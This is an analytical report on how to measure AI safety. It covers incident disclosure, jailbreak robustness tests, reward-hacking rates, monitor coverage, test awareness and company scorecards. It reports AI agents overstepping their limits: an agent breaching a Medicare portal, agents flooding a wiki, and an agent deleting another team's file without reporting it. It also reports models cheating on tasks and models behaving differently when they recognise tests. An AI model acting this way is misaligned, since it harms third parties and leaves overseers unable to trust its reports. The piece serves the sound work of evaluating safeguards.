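At OpenAI, both chances changed sharply in 2026. After July, the company searched the records of what its security team called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for earlier misbehaviour. According to Forlini's October article, it also extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. In September it adopted the disclosure framework. The list of 19 cases would have appeared even if the agents had behaved no worse in 2026 than in 2025. The list is good evidence that such events happen, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they are becoming more common.

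The dates on the list are misleading too, because incidents can take months to discover. The four cases OpenAI published in mid-October had all happened in June, but the company learned of three of them only in August or September. A case from September might therefore still be undiscovered in October. This delay may partly explain why most of the 19 cases date from May or June. OpenAI's agents may also have behaved better since then, because the company has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. To compare two months fairly, an outsider should allow each the same time for its incidents to come to light, for example by counting only those published within 120 days of happening.

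We can only guess how small the chance of disclosure is. Parekh quotes an Axios report of 26 September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. By the same date, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Dividing 19 by either figure would not give a disclosure rate, because many episodes may turn out to be harmless or belong to the same case, but the figures do show that the published list is a small selection.

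The chance of detection is easier to estimate, at least for a company. It can stage unannounced incidents and count how many its monitors catch, which is one of the controlled tests developers run on their safeguards. An outsider can use the fish-counting method described earlier for safety staff. If independent researchers find ten incidents and the company had already logged four of them, its chance of detection is about 40%. This works only if the company lets someone compare the two lists.

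### The penalty for looking harder

Suppose one company has 1,000 incidents, detects 50% of them and publishes 40% of those it detects. Another has 3,000, detects 10% and publishes 5% of those. The public sees 200 incidents at the first company and 15 at the second. Judged by published counts, the second company would seem about 13 times safer, even though it had three times as many incidents.

METR's catalogue is a real example of the distortion. Of its 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports the company publishes with its models, and 3 come from a post by OpenAI. A company that published no such reports might not appear in the catalogue at all, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

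The incentive affects investigators as well. In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, METR writes that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced its judgment as it drafted and edited. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers should expect the tone of such reports to be gentler than their findings warrant.

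A company that stays silent about an incident also risks having someone else reveal it. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for such cases, which it published eleven days later. The chance of being caught therefore gives companies a reason to disclose incidents themselves. That incentive is much stronger when agents leave traces on other people's websites than when they misbehave only on the company's own servers.

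Information security has had the same problem for decades. Its main response is to give each publicly known software flaw a number, called a CVE ID, in a shared catalogue, and to publish rules for which flaws get one. OpenAI has such a policy for its own products. It assigns CVE IDs only to flaws that are exploitable and important, and generally not to flaws on its servers or to misconfigurations. In many cases it reserves the ID once it has confirmed the flaw and begun to fix it, and makes the entry public later.

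Two features of this numbering system would carry over to incidents with AI agents. Outsiders who have the rules know what a count leaves out and can tell when a company narrows it. The company also reserves a number before it publishes the details, so there is a dated entry while the investigation is still going on. A gap in the numbered list would be a reason to ask questions. But the rules can exclude a great deal. An accident like the misconfigured website that exposed Anthropic's plans for Mythos Preview would never receive a number under OpenAI's rules.

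METR wants companies to go further and track incidents systematically, investigating the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review those investigations, with access to training data and the models involved. These measures would weaken the incentive to stay quiet only if every developer had to adopt them, because as long as they are voluntary, the most careful company will look the worst.

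### What to ask about each incident

Four facts about each incident would tell an outsider more than the total.

The first is severity, graded on a scale fixed in advance. OpenAI marked two of its four June cases as "critical", so it already has categories. A separate count for each would keep many trivial cases from hiding a serious one. A good scale would grade both the damage the agent did and what it could have done with the access it gained, because a scale based on damage alone would put near misses at the bottom.

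Time to detection runs from the start of an incident until the company notices it, and time to disclosure runs from detection until the company tells those affected or the public. Both measures are harder to distort than a count, because finding more incidents doesn't automatically make a company's times look worse. But a thorough search of old records lengthens the average time to detection, so incidents found by live monitoring should be listed separately.

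Who found the incident also matters. If outsiders keep finding incidents before the company does, its monitoring is weak, even if it reports few of them.

The table applies these questions to four of OpenAI's incidents.

| Incident | Time to detection | Time from detection to disclosure | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 days | 1 day | Hugging Face |
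| Medicare portal, 19 June | At most 54 days | At least 29 days to the email to the agency, 43 to the public | Australian government |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | 67 to 96 days | About 2 to 6 weeks | OpenAI |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Outside researchers |

The figures for Hugging Face would be far worse if measured from the agents' first unauthorised messages in May. The wiki row is empty because OpenAI did not say what it had known, or when, in its statement about that incident (Fortune, 2026).

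The Medicare breach has the best record of dates, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching old records. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

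OpenAI sent its warning 83 days after the breach. About two-thirds of that time passed before the company had the breach on record, which is a failure of monitoring. OpenAI chose to wait for the remaining third, explaining that it had meant to finish investigating before telling the agencies. It conceded that it should have warned them earlier with what it already knew, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). During the delay, the agency could not repair a flaw it didn't know about, and other attackers could have used the same flaw.

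Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of the breach around 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement. Time to disclosure should be measured up to when someone who can act on the warning receives it, because otherwise a company could shorten it by emailing an address that nobody reads.

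OpenAI took about 20 business days to write to the agency after recording the breach. Under its new framework, OpenAI promises to publish within 6 or 12 business days for simple cases. The framework sets no such deadline for complex cases involving third parties, and the Medicare breach would almost certainly have been one. It allows OpenAI to issue an initial notice before an investigation is finished, as Australia needed in August, but doesn't require it to.

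## Testing the safeguards themselves

A published count of incidents includes only those the company notices and chooses to disclose. An outside tester who tries 1,000 times to get a forbidden answer out of a model avoids both problems, because they know how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Such tests measure protection more directly than any other public indicator, because weaker safeguards produce worse results regardless of what the company spends or promises.

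A single test shows only how strong the safeguards were on one day. To find out whether protection keeps pace, testers have to run the same test on successive models with comparable effort each time. Effort is the hardest part to hold constant, because testers get better with practice. Suppose a team needs ten hours to break a model in January and ten hours to break its successor in July. If the team retests the January model in July and breaks it in five hours, the new safeguards are about twice as hard to defeat as the old ones, even though each took ten hours at first. Testers can make this comparison only while the developer keeps old models available with their original safeguards.

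### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, has tested misuse safeguards for longer than almost anyone else. Its experts try to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different forbidden requests. The time they need to find one is a measure of how strong the safeguards are.

In 2024, basic attacks worked so often that there was little point in timing how long it took to break a model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that AISI tried such attacks on four models, repeating each attack five times, and got harmful answers in 90 to 100% of cases. The table compares later results from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 with a July 2026 test by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California.

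| Tester and date of report | System | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | Leading system, unnamed | 10 minutes of an expert's time |
| AISI, December 2025 | Leading system released six months later, unnamed | Over 7 hours of an expert's time |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
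| FAR.AI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

Between the two systems that AISI timed, the effort grew about 40-fold in six months. Hacking capability, as AISI measures it, grew much more slowly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is about a 2.4-fold increase in six months, although two later models exceeded that trend.

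This is some of the best evidence that protections can improve faster than capability, but it covers very little. AISI doesn't say whether the two systems came from the same developer. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found it much easier to get past the safeguards in other areas. The 10-minute result relied on a weakness that was already public, so fixing that weakness could account for much of the increase. AISI still got past the safeguards both times, as it had with every system it had tested by then.

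Safeguards also differ greatly between developers at any one time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some companies and about five hours for others. FAR.AI found an even wider range when it ran the same attacks on four models under the same conditions. It estimated what an attacker using its automated tools would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) stresses that these estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, attackers with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

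A criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so the average strength of safeguards across developers means little. If all four models could give equally useful help with a weapon, a criminal could get that help for $58, however well Anthropic and OpenAI defended their models. If only the two best-defended models could give it, it would cost over $14,000. Neither test shows which is true, because both measured whether a model complied. AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, since an answer can be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

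AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It compared models' scores on a standard science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, and differences in the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. If that is right, weak safeguards are largely a company's choice. FAR.AI similarly found that every weakness it exploited already had a known defence.

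A developer can game these measures by fixing only the weaknesses that testers report, or by strengthening its safeguards only in the areas they examine. It can also make a model refuse every question about biology, which would improve the result but make the model useless to honest biologists. A good series of tests would therefore include new attacks, areas that earlier tests neglected, and harmless requests that the model should answer.

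Even excellent safeguards on the leading models only delay access to dangerous abilities. AISI estimated in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, and anyone can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. So a dangerous ability that only well-safeguarded models have in January may be available without any safeguards by September.

### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 tests. Some are misuse tests, which measure what happens when a person attacks a model, and the others measure what AI agents do when nobody is attacking them. One of the 17 measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score on a task without doing it properly.

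The test consists of 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. The table shows eight of the 20 models tested. The rates for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

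| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so you can't reliably predict how often a model cheats from which company made it. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation and to Google's line of smaller, cheaper models. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheats about an eighth as often, so a company can make its models more capable and more honest at the same time, which counts against the idea that more capable models must be less safe. But one company's models can't show that greater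 capability caused the improvement, since Google may have trained the newer ones specifically not to cheat.

OpenAI's models provide a counterexample. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that, during a simulated hacking exercise, it attacked outside targets without permission more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The comparison is close to fair because AISI ran the same test on successive models from one developer. AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so the result shows the model's tendencies, not how well customers or bystanders were protected. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Evidently, more capable models can behave better or worse than earlier ones, depending on the behaviour and on what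 the developer did about it.

Cheating can become more dangerous even if models cheat no more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful. Suppose a model and its successor each cheat in 1% of runs, but the successor can break into ten times as many systems when it cheats. An outsider who looked only at the rate would miss the increased danger.

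The measured cheating rate also depends on how carefully someone checks for cheating. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises. He found that 37.1% of the apparent successes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same exercises had found 0.3% and 3.4%. The audits covered different models and counted in different ways, so better detection can't explain the whole difference. But NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its figures include only the cheating its tool detected, and AISI calls its own cheating rates lower bounds.

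Cheating also distorts the other side of the comparison by inflating measured capability. In Kouremetis's test, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Comparing safeguards with the higher figure would overstate how far the models had got ahead. With the strictest warning against cheating, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, so two testers can compare cheating rates only if they gave the models the same instructions.

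Gray Swan's rates may not hold for agents that work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated when they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs agents in large teams therefore needs to test them in teams, since a rate of 1% for single agents could greatly understate the risk.

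### Whether monitors catch what agents do

Developers also use monitors, often other AI models, that can block an agent's action before it does harm. In its September 2026 snapshot of its own AI development, Anthropic measured AI-led research, compute and oversight of internal agents. Agents now delegate dozens of tasks to other agents, as Wheatley notes, so employees can no longer follow everything the agents do. Only about one in 2,000 transcripts flagged by Anthropic's automatic review reaches a person.

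That small fraction could mean that nearly all the flagged transcripts were harmless, or that the automatic checks dismissed some serious cases. The share of actions that a monitor blocks is ambiguous in the same way. If the monitor never blocks harmless actions,

share blocked = coverage × share of actions that are harmful × chance of catching a harmful action

Coverage is the share of all actions that the monitor examines. The two invented companies below block the same number of actions per million.

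| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Harmful actions per million | 12.5 | 200 |
| Chance of catching a harmful action it examines | 80% | 10% |
| Actions blocked per million | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful actions not blocked, per million | 2.5 | 190 |

Company A has well-behaved agents and a good monitor, while Company B has badly behaved agents and a poor monitor. If each company ran 100,000 agents that took 1,000 actions a day, Company A's monitor would miss 250 harmful actions a day and Company B's would miss 19,000. A high blocking rate wouldn't show that a monitor is good, because the rate is also high when a monitor blocks many harmless actions.

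A company can tell these cases apart with staged incidents like those described earlier. If it plants 200 harmful actions and the monitor blocks 160, the chance of catching one is about 80%. To estimate the share of all actions that are harmful, the company divides the share blocked by the coverage times this chance. For Company A, that is 10 ÷ (1 × 0.8), or 12.5 per million. The estimate is too low if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than the planted kind, or if agents behave worse where nobody monitors them. The blocking rate would be much more informative if companies published it alongside the results of these staged incidents.

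Coverage deserves particular attention because it can fail unnoticed. METR found that routine monitoring could have caught all the agent incidents in its catalogue if the developers had applied it. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrongly configured switch kept Anthropic's filter for biological risks from running on a system that collected feedback from about 50,000 contractors. The system handled 133 million conversations in that time, and a record of zero blocked conversations would have looked like perfect behaviour. A later search found no misuse that had given anyone practical help.

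Monitors can also become less effective even if nobody changes them. On 2 December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on tests of frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind the warning, adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". One reason to expect this is that a more capable model can do a harder task while writing down fewer steps, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

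The warning is strong evidence that protections are falling behind, because AISI predicted the decline in May, then measured the same properties in new models, and doesn't sell a competing product. AISI had already written in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that progress in capability had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. Monitors may still work most of the time, since the properties may have weakened from a high level and developers can respond with better monitors. But a company that keeps its monitoring budget and methods constant should now expect to catch less.

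### Models that recognise tests, and tests that leak

Every test in which an agent could misbehave depends on the agent acting as it would in real use. In late 2025 AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its tests for signs of models deliberately underperforming. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. By 2026 test awareness was a serious enough problem to undermine the Apollo Research tests of Claude 4.6 mentioned earlier.

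If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test,

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose two successive models each fail 5% of the time in real use but never fail a test they recognise. If the first recognises half of the tests, its measured failure rate will be 2.5%. If the second recognises nine-tenths of them, its measured rate will be 0.5%, a fivefold improvement on paper even though the two behave equally badly in real use. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that treats a situation as simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

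Testers can make tests harder for models to recognize by using more realistic scenarios or replaying real tasks. They can also report how often models mention being tested. A fall in the failure rate is much more convincing if recognition hasn't also risen. But models may notice a test without mentioning it, so the reported recognition rate is a minimum.

Developers can also train their models on public tests. A model trained on one scenario may behave well in it and badly in a slightly different one. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. Secrecy helps less over time, because a developer that sees its scores after every release can still learn which kinds of scenario matter and train on similar ones.

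Testers can detect this by using new items. If a model cheats in 1% of the old scenarios and 6% of new ones of similar difficulty, its developer has probably trained for the test, intentionally or not. But replacing the items makes scores harder to compare over time, since a change could come from the new items. Testers can correct for this by running the old and new versions on the same models for one round. If those models fail twice as often on the new version, testers can allow for that factor when they compare later results with earlier ones.

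### How many clean runs are enough

A test without a single failure doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough clean runs that a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

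0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The usual rule of thumb is 3 divided by the rate, which gives 3,000 runs. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total to make the same claim. If the checker detects only half of all failures, the tester needs about 6,000 runs even when no failures are detected.

This limits what small tests can show. A test with 25 scenarios and five runs of each has 125 runs, so a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 2.4%. If a model always did the same thing in all five runs of a scenario, there would be only 25 independent results, and the limit would be about 11%. Gray Swan's test must have more than 125 runs, because some scenarios have several variants. Even so, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, though the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

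Large competitions can test for much lower failure rates. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The most robust of the 24 ranked models, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts, or 3 in 1,000, so no ranked model met the standard of 1 in 1,000 against determined attackers.

For agents, even that standard would be far too weak. The hypothetical company described earlier had 12 harmful incidents per billion actions. To show with 95% confidence that a new model's rate was lower, it would need about 250 million actions with no harmful incidents. No outside tester could check that many by hand, so evidence about such rare failures has to come mostly from monitoring real use. That evidence depends on how much of the use the monitor covers and how likely it is to catch a harmful action.

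## What the published scorecards measure

Several organisations combine some of these indicators into one score per company. The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. A December 2025 study scored only the companies' safety frameworks. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

### How the AI Safety Index is made

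The institute chose nine companies, using an April 2026 public ranking of models and evidence that each company was still investing in frontier AI. It also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from companies' documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. To fill gaps, it sent every company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

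Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest in existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine companies got an F in this domain, and none did better than a D+.

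Scores round down to the nearest letter grade, so a small change in the score can change the grade. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after the previous edition because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

### One company under two weightings

The table shows Anthropic's overall score recalculated from its six letter grades. One column weights the domains equally, as the institute does. The other gives half the weight to existential safety, as someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI might.

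| Domain | What it covers | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Equal weights | Half on existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and outsiders | 6 | C+ (2.3) | 16.7% | 10% |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 9 | B− (2.7) | 16.7% | 10% |
| Safety frameworks | The published policy | 4 | B− (2.7) | 16.7% | 10% |
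| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling very capable AI | 4 | D+ (1.3) | 16.7% | 50% |
| Governance and accountability | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | 4 | B (3.0) | 16.7% | 10% |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, voluntary codes, positions on AI laws | 10 | B+ (3.3) | 16.7% | 10% |
| Overall | | 37 | | 2.55 (C+) | 2.05 (C) |

The equal-weight result is slightly below the published 2.66 because the letter grades omit the fractions in the underlying scores. Moving the weight to existential safety lowers Anthropic's score by half a grade point, which is more than its published lead over OpenAI.

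The order of the top two companies is more reliable than the scores themselves. Anthropic would stay ahead of OpenAI under almost any weighting, because OpenAI leads only in risk assessment, where both have a C+. Lower rankings depend more on the weighting. Meta's published score is 1.32 and Alibaba Cloud's is 0.87, but if current harms made up half the total, their letter grades would put Alibaba Cloud ahead, 1.09 to 0.91. Because the grades are rounded, that small difference is uncertain.

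### Credit for disclosure

Information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, or 27%, but only a sixth of the overall score, because the domains count equally. A company could raise its grade in this domain from a D to a B without changing its safeguards, and its overall score would rise by 0.33 points, more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Openness deserves some credit, because outsiders need information about a company's protections to test them. But one of the ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute lists that statement among its own projects, and a company with excellent protections could still disagree with it.

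Disclosure also affects grades in the other five domains, because reviewers can grade only the evidence they have. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It can't verify companies' claims, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Reviewers credited Google DeepMind for matching its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, but couldn't tell which level the company had reached. A high grade is therefore very little evidence that a company could prevent the theft of its model weights.

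Companies pay attention to the index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". The index therefore gives companies a reason to improve, but also a reason to start with whatever earns the most credit for the least work. The institute publishes advice on how each company can raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Publishing a whistleblowing policy does take modest effort, but other recommendations would take more, such as asking Anthropic to restore the promise to pause that it weakened.

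Mistral, which came last, objected that the approach penalises developers of open models. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt its models and can add the controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training. A developer can hardly do that once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and had not published it when the institute graded the company two years later.

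### Scoring the document

The December study looked only at such frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared those of 12 companies with the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They did the work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. They used 65 criteria in four dimensions, each of which makes up a quarter of the total:

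- Identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it might discover new ones.
- Analysis: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements trigger a response.
- Treatment: what protections it will use, and how it checks that they work.
- Governance: who makes the decisions, and who oversees them.

Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

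| Framework | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
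| Best score on each criterion, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Here the order of the top two does depend on the weights. If governance were left out of the score, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, ranks third, but that result also needs some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as the study discloses.

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provisions that any of the 12 had already written. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that much better frameworks are feasible now. The score would also be easy to game, because a company at the median could triple it by copying its rivals' text without changing how it handles its models.

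A high score means outsiders can tell what a company has promised, which makes a broken promise easier to prove, but it doesn't show that the promise is good or that the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a danger in time. They also note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. A company with strong practices gets a low score if it doesn't write them down.

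California's SB 53 ties a large developer's conduct to its published framework by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time the developer violates it. The law could also lower scores, because a company that fears fines has a reason to use vaguer wording, such as "we may consider", that it cannot violate.

The most useful finding for the required-level claim is that all 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, which is the largest risk a company is willing to accept. Without a stated tolerance, even an outsider who knew everything about a company's protections couldn't tell whether they met the company's own standard.

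The index and the study agree about the leading frameworks, but they aren't independent. The institute took the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. Anthropic's B− in that domain and its 34% in the study are less contradictory than they look, because SaferAI deliberately chose a standard from industries with decades of practice and scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite.

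### Whether the scores show a trend

The next table compares the latest scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
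| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time, but several other things changed between December and July. The average score fell from 1.56 to 1.27, and about two-fifths of that fall came from adding Mistral. For the eight companies in both editions, the average fell to 1.39.

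Two reviewers left and one joined. Suppose all the reviewers grade every domain, and the two who left were half a grade point more generous than everyone else. Their departure alone would lower every company's score by 0.125, about four times as much as OpenAI's score fell.

The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain. Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also abandoned earlier bans on it. When reviewers apply an indicator unevenly, it can change the gaps between companies' scores as well as the average score.

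The evidence behind the scores changed too. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI answered the survey for the December edition and Meta didn't, while in 2026 Meta answered and xAI didn't. xAI's score fell and Meta's rose. Nearly half of the survey questions concern whistleblowing, which is part of the governance domain. In that domain, xAI fell from a D to an F and Meta rose from a D to a D+. The companies' conduct may have changed as well, but readers can't tell from the scores how much of the change reflects conduct and how much reflects willingness to answer the survey.

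DeepSeek's score almost tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half. The company had no published safety framework in either of the last two editions, so changes in the grading are a more likely explanation than a temporary increase in safety work.

Anthropic's overall score hardly changed between December and July, but its grades for risk assessment and information sharing fell, and its other four domain grades rose. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B−, even though the panel faulted it for retreating from commitments to pause, and one reviewer judged that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel faulted three other companies for similar retreats, yet only Google DeepMind's framework grade fell, while OpenAI's stayed the same and Meta's rose. The grades alone don't reveal these retreats, which are one of the index's most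 important findings, possibly because more detailed frameworks made up for the weaker commitments.

Even with the same companies, reviewers and questions, a stable grade would be ambiguous, because

change in grade = change in protection − change in the reviewers' standard

If reviewers expect more as models become more dangerous, a company that keeps the same grade is keeping pace. If their standard is fixed, the same grade means that protection stayed the same while capability rose, so the company is falling behind. Reviewers may also raise their standard for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a new law. A company that keeps its grade has then improved its protection, but perhaps not by enough to keep pace.

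The institute asks reviewers to grade against absolute standards, which suggests that the standards stay fixed. But it also gives them summaries of new laws and voluntary codes as context, and leaves the judgment to them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Russell, one of the reviewers, as looking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. If he graded by that standard, a company could improve a great deal without getting a better grade from him. Other scorecards change their standards openly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, for example, raised its standards and added indicators for its 2025 edition.

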